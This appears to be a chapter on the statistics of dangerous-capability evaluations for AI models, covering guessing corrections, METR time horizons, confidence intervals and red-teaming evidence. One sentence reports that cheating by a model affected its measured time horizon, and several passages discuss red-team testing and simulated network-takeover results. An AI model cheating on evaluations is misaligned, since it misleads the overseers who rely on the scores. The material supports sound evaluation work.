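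The assumption of random guessing often fails. If a model can rule out two options on every question it can't answer, it will guess correctly on half of those questions, and a score of 55% would mean that it can answer only 10% of the test without guessing. If the wrong options are so plausible that the model guesses correctly only 10% of the time, the same score would mean that it can answer 50% without guessing. A model may also favour the first option, which raises or lowers its score depending on where the test's designer put the correct answers. If it declines to answer when unsure, its score needs no correction for guessing.

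A model can also know the answer and still get the question wrong. Jo and Wilson describe skill-based theories with a guess probability, g, for test-takers who lack the required skills, and a slip probability, s, for those who have them. The share of questions the model knows is then (score − g) / (1 − s − g). With a slip probability of 5% and random guessing among four options (g = 25%), a score of 55% corresponds to 43% known. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with 1 − s as the sensitivity and 1 − g as the specificity.

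Evaluators can check for random guessing by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times out of four. Consistent answers don't prove knowledge, since wording or style may draw the model to the same option each time. Asking for a written answer without giving options is a stronger check, though it makes the task harder.

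### Reading a level from a difficulty curve

A single average leaves out how hard the solved tasks were. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), proposes a method that keeps this information. The evaluator sorts tasks into difficulty levels, calculates the success rate at each level and plots the results. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and reads off the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

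Suppose another model attempts 50 programs, with ten at each of five levels and four attempts at each program.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 40 | 40 | 36 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Success rate | 100% | 90% | 45% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The curve crosses 10% just above level 4 and 50% just below level 3. If the capability threshold is at level 4, the model reaches it by the 10% rule but falls well short by the 50% rule. Which rule is right depends on whether the user can retry.

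At low rates, the result depends on very few successes. If experts rejected two of the five repairs at level 4, the rate there would be 7.5% and the model would no longer reach the threshold. It also matters whether the five successes came from two programs or five, as it did in cases A and B.

Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but considers it necessary because decision-makers often need one. It compares the levels for several capabilities with the combinations that a threat requires. In its example of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, a model that can only write targeted phishing messages poses little risk, but the risk rises sharply if the model also has basic skills in exploiting systems and moving between them.

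### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For most of its tasks, it pays experts to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that relates the chance of success to human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on tasks that take people t minutes, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β measures how steeply success falls each time t doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

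METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The gap was much wider in METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14. Under a policy that set its capability threshold at eight-hour tasks, the capability would count as present at 50% and absent at 80%.

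Continuing the same curve would put the 90% horizon at about 14 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 9 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart based on it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. This is a fair warning to an employer who takes a 12-hour horizon to mean 12 hours of dependable work. But GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks showed that a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always solves could rely on it for those. When a capability is dangerous, requiring even 50% success before counting it as present may be too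 strict.

The figures also depend on the tasks and on the people METR timed. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained with clear success criteria. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers with little background on the project, so a task that takes them eight hours may take an experienced employee less time. A horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

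METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed the doubling time of horizons by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than any individual horizon, which is a problem for an evaluator who has to compare one model's horizon with a fixed number of hours.

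### What the shape of the curve adds

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that the logistic curve is convenient but is not based on a theory of problem-solving. The paper also tests a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, and the two curves rank models similarly. The choice of curve matters more for the 80% horizon, which is always 32% of the 50% horizon under exponential decay but about 20% under the logistic curve with a β of 0.6.

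An evaluator can estimate a horizon from an average score alone. METR did this for benchmarks that had published only overall scores by assuming a β of 0.6 and finding the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose a set has equal numbers of tasks that take 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. A model that averages 50% gets a horizon of 2 hours, and one that averages 65% gets about 5.5 hours. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the set's median task length, and recommends using individual task results when available.

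The logistic curve converts equal gains in score into roughly equal multiples of time, but scores still have to keep rising. *How to game the METR plot* therefore goes too far when it concludes from a similar calculation that the steady doubling of horizons follows almost automatically from the curve. As Nguyen and Fithian note, release dates are not used to fit the curve, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

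Their own criticism is that equal multiples of time do not always represent equal gains in ability. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. The improvement was mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old. But difficulty could also level off over some range of longer tasks, and a check based on the straight line would not reveal it.

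Fitting the curve also requires tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a later estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When a model fails too few tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The way cheating was treated affected GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon even more.

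In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

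Task length is only one source of difficulty. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied much more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of that variation may reflect differences in task length, but a manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from the success rates for each kind of work than from a time horizon.

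### Item response theory

Item response theory, described earlier, estimates task difficulty from the models' results instead of from how long the tasks take humans. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If all models attempt the same tasks equally often, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their mean success rates.

The theory is more useful when models have attempted different tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of testing agents on only part of a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 Codex failed 27.4% of tasks in random samples, but 53.0% of the tasks that a model judge had picked as difficult. Judged by the raw averages, these would look like results from very different agents. An evaluator could put both samples on one scale by using other agents'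 results to estimate how difficult the tasks are. Tasks that about half of the agents solve are the most informative for comparing agents, because a task that every agent solves or every agent fails does not distinguish between them.

The ability scale has no natural units, so a decision-maker cannot interpret an ability of 1.3. Nguyen and Fithian describe time horizons as a way to anchor such a scale to something people understand. This works only if the time a task takes people predicts how difficult it is for models. It does for METR's software tasks as a whole, but METR found only a weak relationship for video understanding.

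### The debate over sudden jumps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks models performed at chance until they reached a certain size and then did much better. They called these "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* lists multi-step reasoning among the examples. Such jumps would be a problem for evaluators, because testing one model would give them little warning of what the next could do.

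In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the outputs. If a task has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten rises like this:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As a model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70%, an all-or-nothing score stays near zero, and it climbs steeply only after that. The mean subtask score rises steadily throughout. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted earlier results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

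Later work found jumps that this explanation does not cover. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, accuracy, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve once the training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

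*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting points. The models' results fell into two clusters, and the clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in language models. Both papers studied small models, so their results show that real jumps can happen, but not how often they happen in frontier models.

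The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search a large collection of tasks. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have met it, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the choice of metric depends on what counts as mastering the task. For example, getting nine steps out of ten right may be useless to someone who needs a working program.

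A capability evaluator should therefore keep the all-or-nothing score if the claim is about whole tasks, even if that score jumps. The mean subtask score is useful as an early warning. In the ten-step example, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes only 11% of tasks and seems far from a 28% cut-off, but it would reach that cut-off if it succeeded at 88% of steps. The findings on training loss suggest that even a continuous score may sometimes give little warning.

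## How certain the result is

The experts who regraded the bug-fixing model's outputs found that 20% of its repairs work, which is below the 28% cut-off. But the evaluator tested only 50 programs, and another 50 of the same kind would probably have given a different rate. Before calling the capability absent, the evaluator has to work out how far the true success rate, over all the programs the claim covers, could be from 20%.

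### Intervals for a success rate

Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The 95% means that if they repeated the whole evaluation many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is called the method's coverage.

The textbook method, the Wald interval, assumes that observed rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true rate:

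p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of independent observations. With one success in ten attempts, the interval runs from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no successes in ten attempts, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. Such zero-width intervals are common when the true success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model's true success rate is 2%, 74% of evaluations with 15 tasks will contain no successes, and all of their intervals will miss the true rate.

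*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a 20-question test in which a model spells strings using 26 tools, one per letter. A model that got all 20 right would have a Wald interval from 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate p instead of once from the observed rate p̂. It contains every p for which p̂ is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that this has roughly the same effect as adding two successes and two failures to the data. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

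The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities directly. For three successes in ten attempts, its lower end is 6.7%, because a model with that success rate would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of evaluations. Its upper end is 65.2%, because a model with that rate would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about the rate before the test. The common Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the results. A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but only for someone who accepts the prior. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

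Arawjo simulated evaluations with up to 100 tasks and true success rates from 2% to 98%. The last column shows each method's result for three successes in ten.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting | Coverage with 15 tasks | Average width (points) | Interval for 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 18.2 | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 20.9 | 10.8% to 60.3% |
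| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 20.2 | 9.3% to 60.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 23.0 | 6.7% to 65.2% |

On samples from real benchmarks, where extreme rates were less common, the Wald interval's coverage improved to 91%, compared with 96% for Wilson. Wilson and Jeffreys perform about equally well, and Arawjo recommends Wilson mainly to stay with non-Bayesian methods. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, did as badly as the Wald interval on pass-or-fail data, and Arawjo advises against using it with fewer than 100 observations.

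Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary on average, but their coverage never falls below 95% when the observations are independent. This makes them a sensible choice when wrongly excluding a high success rate would be dangerous.

### Three completions of a simulated network attack

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts by the model at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, the model finished the attack three times and completed 22 steps on average.

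Three completions in ten attempts show that the model can finish this attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty may not matter to someone who can retry, because even at 7%, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one completion. But if a policy set its cut-off at 10% per attempt, the result wouldn't settle whether the model exceeds it, since a model with a true rate of 10% would finish at least three times in ten about 7% of the time.

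A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Completions of The Last Ones rose from three to six, but a gap of that size between two equally good versions would not be surprising (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37).

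The result on Cooling Tower looks like stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. But a model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%.

All these intervals cover only the chance variation between attempts on the same network, not the differences between that network and others. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it limits its claim to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker can already reach. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models intervene to protect users, ran each model 30 times per condition on one scenario and warns that its intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios.

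### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

The same problem affects the bug-fixing evaluation, whose 200 attempts cover only 50 programs. In case A, the model repaired 10 programs in all four attempts and never repaired the other 40. If the evaluator treats the 200 attempts as independent, the Wald interval runs from 14.5% to 25.5%. The whole interval is below 28%, so the capability would count as absent.

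But in case A, the first attempt at each program perfectly predicts the other three, so those three add no information about other programs. The real sample is 50 programs, 10 of which the model can repair. The interval is then about 9% to 31%, which includes the cut-off, so the result is undecided. Wilson intervals, which are 15% to 26% for 200 attempts and 11% to 33% for 50 programs, lead to the same two verdicts.

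Most evaluations fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure how alike the attempts at one task are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With B attempts per task, the design effect is

1 + ρ × (B − 1)

and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. In case A, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 4, which leaves 50 effective observations. If ρ were 0.5, there would be 80, and the interval would run from 11.2% to 28.8%. The result is undecided whenever ρ is above about 0.36. High values are likely in practice, given that METR's models had the same outcome in every run on most tasks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allowed for clustering were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

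An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by calculating the success rate on each program and using those 50 rates as the data. The standard error is the standard deviation of the rates divided by √50. This is 5.7 points in case A, where every rate is 0% or 100%. It is only 1.4 points in case B, where the model repaired 40 programs once each, so every rate is 0% or 25%. Results this even would be suspicious in a real evaluation, since chance alone would give some programs two or three successes.

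With few tasks, the interval also needs to be slightly wider, because the evaluator estimates the variation between tasks from a small sample. Anglin simulated this problem with texts from different people, where each person corresponds to a task. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, one type of interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time after correction for clustering alone, and 94.7% of the time after a further correction for the small number of people. With 50 tasks, the second correction makes little difference.

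If the evaluator in case A had run 100 attempts on each program instead of four, the interval would still be 9% to 31%. Using the original 200 attempts on 200 different programs would have narrowed it to about 14.5% to 25.5%, if the success rate had stayed at 20%. Repeated attempts are useful when the claim concerns retrying or dependability, but new tasks are more useful for a claim about a whole class of tasks. The new tasks have to be truly different from one another. If the 10 programs that the model repaired were all versions of the timesheet program, even a sample size of 50 would be an overstatement.

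Reports do not always give enough data to use the right unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines a figure that Anthropic published for Claude 2. The model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, so the exact confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters more because users receive answers.

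### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose another model attempts each of the 50 programs once and fails every time. If its true success rate were p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the evaluator sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 programs, p is 5.8%. A model with a higher success rate would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one success. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p is approximately 3/n, which gives 6% here.

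The formula also gives the number of trials needed to rule out a chosen rate. An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. These numbers assume independent trials. If the model had failed all four attempts at each of the 50 programs, treating them as 200 independent trials would lower the bound to 1.5%. But the evaluator cannot estimate ρ when every attempt fails, so 5.8% is the safer bound.

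A low success rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying. At 5.8% per attempt, 50 further independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. More generally, an evaluator whose n attempts all failed cannot rule out that an attacker with n attempts would probably succeed. If users made a million attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, about 10,000 would succeed, and 1% is about the highest rate that 299 failures out of 299 attempts cannot rule out. Retrying helps less if the successes are concentrated in a few tasks, as they are in case A.

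### Testing a claim of absence

A statistical test starts by assuming one hypothesis and rejects it only if the data contradict it. If the assumed hypothesis is that the capability is absent, a very small evaluation will nearly always fail to reject it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the opposite assumption, that the true success rate is at or above a threshold. The evaluator concludes that the rate is lower only if the model succeeds so rarely that this assumption becomes implausible.

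If the 50 programs in case A are treated as the sample, a model with a true repair rate of exactly 28%, the cut-off, would repair 10 or fewer of them in 13% of evaluations. The result therefore does not meet the usual 5% standard, which would have required eight or fewer repairs.

This test often fails to confirm that a capability is absent even when it is. If the model's true rate were 20%, it would repair eight or fewer programs in only 31% of evaluations. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below 28% would need about 180 programs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited negative findings come from evaluations too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A small evaluation causes missed capabilities only if the evaluator records an inconclusive result as absent instead of undecided.

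Evaluators can use fewer attempts by checking the results as they arrive. In a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, the evaluator chooses two success rates, one high enough to matter and one low enough to accept. The range between them is called an indifference region, where either answer is acceptable. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes how the test works for software whose behaviour is partly random.

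Suppose 10% is dangerous, 1% is acceptable, and the evaluator tolerates a 5% risk of error in each direction. After every attempt, the evaluator calculates

(probability of the results so far if the rate is 1%) / (probability of the results so far if the rate is 10%)

Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The evaluator concludes that the rate is acceptable once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and that it is dangerous once the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. (Legay and Delahaye print these two decisions the other way round, apparently by mistake, since every success lowers the ratio.)

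With these limits, the evaluator can stop and call the rate acceptable after 31 failures in a row, or dangerous after two successes within the first 19 attempts. After a single success, the evaluator needs 56 failures in total to call the rate acceptable. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes about 40 attempts on average, compared with 61 for a test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error limits. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% from their own sequential test when the capability is absent.

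Stopping early also limits which success rates the evaluator can rule out. For example, 31 failures exclude a rate of 10% but not one of 9%. The evaluator must also set the stopping limits in advance. Recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt and stopping as soon as it supports a verdict leads to an error rate far above 5%.

Testing several capabilities raises the chance of wrongly concluding that at least one is absent. If a model were exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and an evaluator tested each one separately at the 5% level, that chance would be about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, an evaluator would need 528 failures in a row for each, instead of 299, to rule out a 1% success rate. A developer that releases a model only if all ten tests find the capability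 absent doesn't need the correction, because a model with even one of the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of being released.

The cut-off may be uncertain too. The junior programmers' 28% comes from 14 repairs out of 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 17% to 42%. The calculations above treat 28% as exact, which is right if the evaluator has adopted it as a fixed standard, but not if the evaluator is claiming that the model is worse than junior programmers in general.

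### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur examines negative results using red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Suppose that before the test, a model's rate of harmful outputs is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% of prompts. After 520 prompts without a harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%, because a model with either rate would quite often produce no harmful outputs in 520 prompts.

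The size of the prompt set matters most when harmful outputs are rare. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful outputs at all:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such sets can provide good evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but hardly any about harms that occur once in ten thousand. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. For a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no harm in any of those trials would not even halve the odds of that rate relative to one half as high. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of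 harm is this rare, but says that developers would need other evidence if it were.

One harmful output can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the rates being compared. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful output in 520 prompts raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, a larger change than a clean result would cause. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would have produced about five harmful outputs.

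Skilled testers can learn much more from each trial than they would from a fixed prompt. Kaur describes a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

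A campaign counts as one trial, even if the tester sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To check whether the 90% figure is realistic, evaluators need to run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability (a positive control). According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

These calculations concern harm rates, which depend on both a model's capabilities and how often it refuses. The same mathematics applies to success rates in a capability evaluation, but the result holds only under the conditions of the test, and weak elicitation could still explain the failures. Like Barnett and Thiergart, Kaur finds that a test with no harmful outputs, however many prompts it covers, is almost no evidence about whether any procedure could make the model produce one.

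### A biology trial that found no significant difference

Comparisons between groups raise the same problem, because a study may find no significant difference when it is too small to detect a real one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

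The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it, and nine completions in total were too few to tell which, if either, was true. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

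Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (p = 0.025), though this was one of many comparisons. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks of the trial in a Bayesian model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Pooling makes better use of the data than an analysis of nine completions does, but it assumes the tasks have something in common. The researchers also chose this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the main one.

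The trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase in novices' success with mid-2025 models, but it does not settle whether success doubles. Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on how large an effect would matter.

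## Reaching a determination from the results

In case A of the bug-fixing example, the model repaired 10 of the 50 programs. The Wilson interval around that 20% runs from 11% to 33%, which includes the 28% cut-off. An evaluator who could answer only "present" or "absent" would be close to guessing, so the decision rule needs a third answer. As with the cut-off, the evaluator should fix the rule before seeing the results.

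### Present, absent or undecided

The capability is present if the whole interval lies above the cut-off. It is absent if the whole interval lies below the cut-off and the elicitation was adequate. In every other case the result is undecided.

A finding that a model lacks a capability requires adequate elicitation, because a poor prompt or a small budget can hide a capability the model has. A finding that the capability is present does not, since poor elicitation cannot create a capability, but it does depend on sound tasks and correct grades.

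With 50 programs, each counted once, the capability is present if the model repairs at least 21 and absent if it repairs 7 or fewer. Anything from 8 to 20 repairs (16% to 40%) is undecided. With 500 programs, the undecided range would shrink to about 24% to 32%.

If the evaluator used the expert panel's cut-off of 35%, the whole interval in case A would lie below it. The capability would still not count as absent, because the score was rising when the model reached the limit of 4 million tokens. The evaluator would have to raise the limit and run the programs again.

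A score in the range for "present" can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, includes a test of running influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it could not separate strong models, and because it measured success on simulated people.

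### What each error costs

A developer can leave a verdict undecided, but it still has to release the model or hold it back. Let q be the probability that the model has the capability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting as if the capability is absent has an expected cost of q × M, and acting as if it is present has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. The second is cheaper when

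q > F / (F + M)

If missing a capability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act as if the capability is present whenever q, the probability that it is present, is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The threshold is higher for a company that wants a model to fix its bugs and would lose four times as much by buying one that can't as by passing up one that can. It should buy the model only if q is above 80%.

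An evaluator can also account for these consequences in the verdict by tolerating one error more than the other. The table shows how many repairs out of 50 programs lead to each verdict. The error rates are for a model whose true success rate is exactly 28%.

| Evaluator | Missed capability tolerated | False alarm tolerated | Absent | Undecided | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both errors alike | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0–7 | 8–20 | 21–50 |
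| Institute testing for danger | 1% | 20% | 0–6 | 7–17 | 18–50 |
| Company buying the model | 20% | 1% | 0–10 | 11–22 | 23–50 |

With 10 repairs in case A, the company can call the capability absent, but the institute has to keep testing. If an evaluator adjusts the verdict, a reader who sees only "present" can't tell whether the evidence was strong or the evaluator was cautious. A clearer report gives the verdict from the ordinary interval and states separately how the developer will treat the model.

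### What a negative result leaves open

The probability q depends on how often the test gets models right, and on how likely the capability was beforehand. For a test of models, sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that it finds, and specificity is the share of models without it that it clears. After a negative result,

q = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

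where the prior is the probability before the test. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the results are:

| Prior | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 77% |
| 60% | 25% | 92% |

A developer that acts on any probability above 10% that a model has the capability would treat the model as safe after a negative result if the prior was 10%, but not if it was 60%. A prior of 60% might be reasonable if the previous model had just missed the threshold and the new one is clearly stronger, so the same negative result can justify releasing one model but not its successor.

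The sensitivity is the weak point because measuring it requires many models known to have the capability, and for a dangerous capability there may be none. If the sensitivity were 50% instead of 80%, a negative result would lower a prior of 60% only to 45%. An evaluator who can't estimate the sensitivity well should at least show how the conclusion changes over a plausible range.

### Combining several tests

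Most determinations use more than one test. Suppose five independent tests each flag 80% of models that have the capability and 5% of models that don't.

| Rule for "present" | Capable models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the five passed | 99.97% | 23% |
| At least three passed | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five passed | 33% | almost none |

Requiring three passes looks best here, but only because the tests are independent. If faulty agent software made a capable model fail all five tests in one of every ten evaluations, evaluators would detect 85% of capable models by requiring three passes, and only 90% even with the "any" rule. Running five tests with the same software and the same prompt protects much less against missing a capability than making five separate attempts to elicit it.

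The right rule also depends on how the tests relate to the harm. If five tests cover different routes to the same attack, one pass is enough for concern. If they cover five steps that the attack requires, a model acting alone has to pass all of them. But a person who can already do four of the steps needs the model's help with only the fifth, so a pass on that test can be enough for concern.

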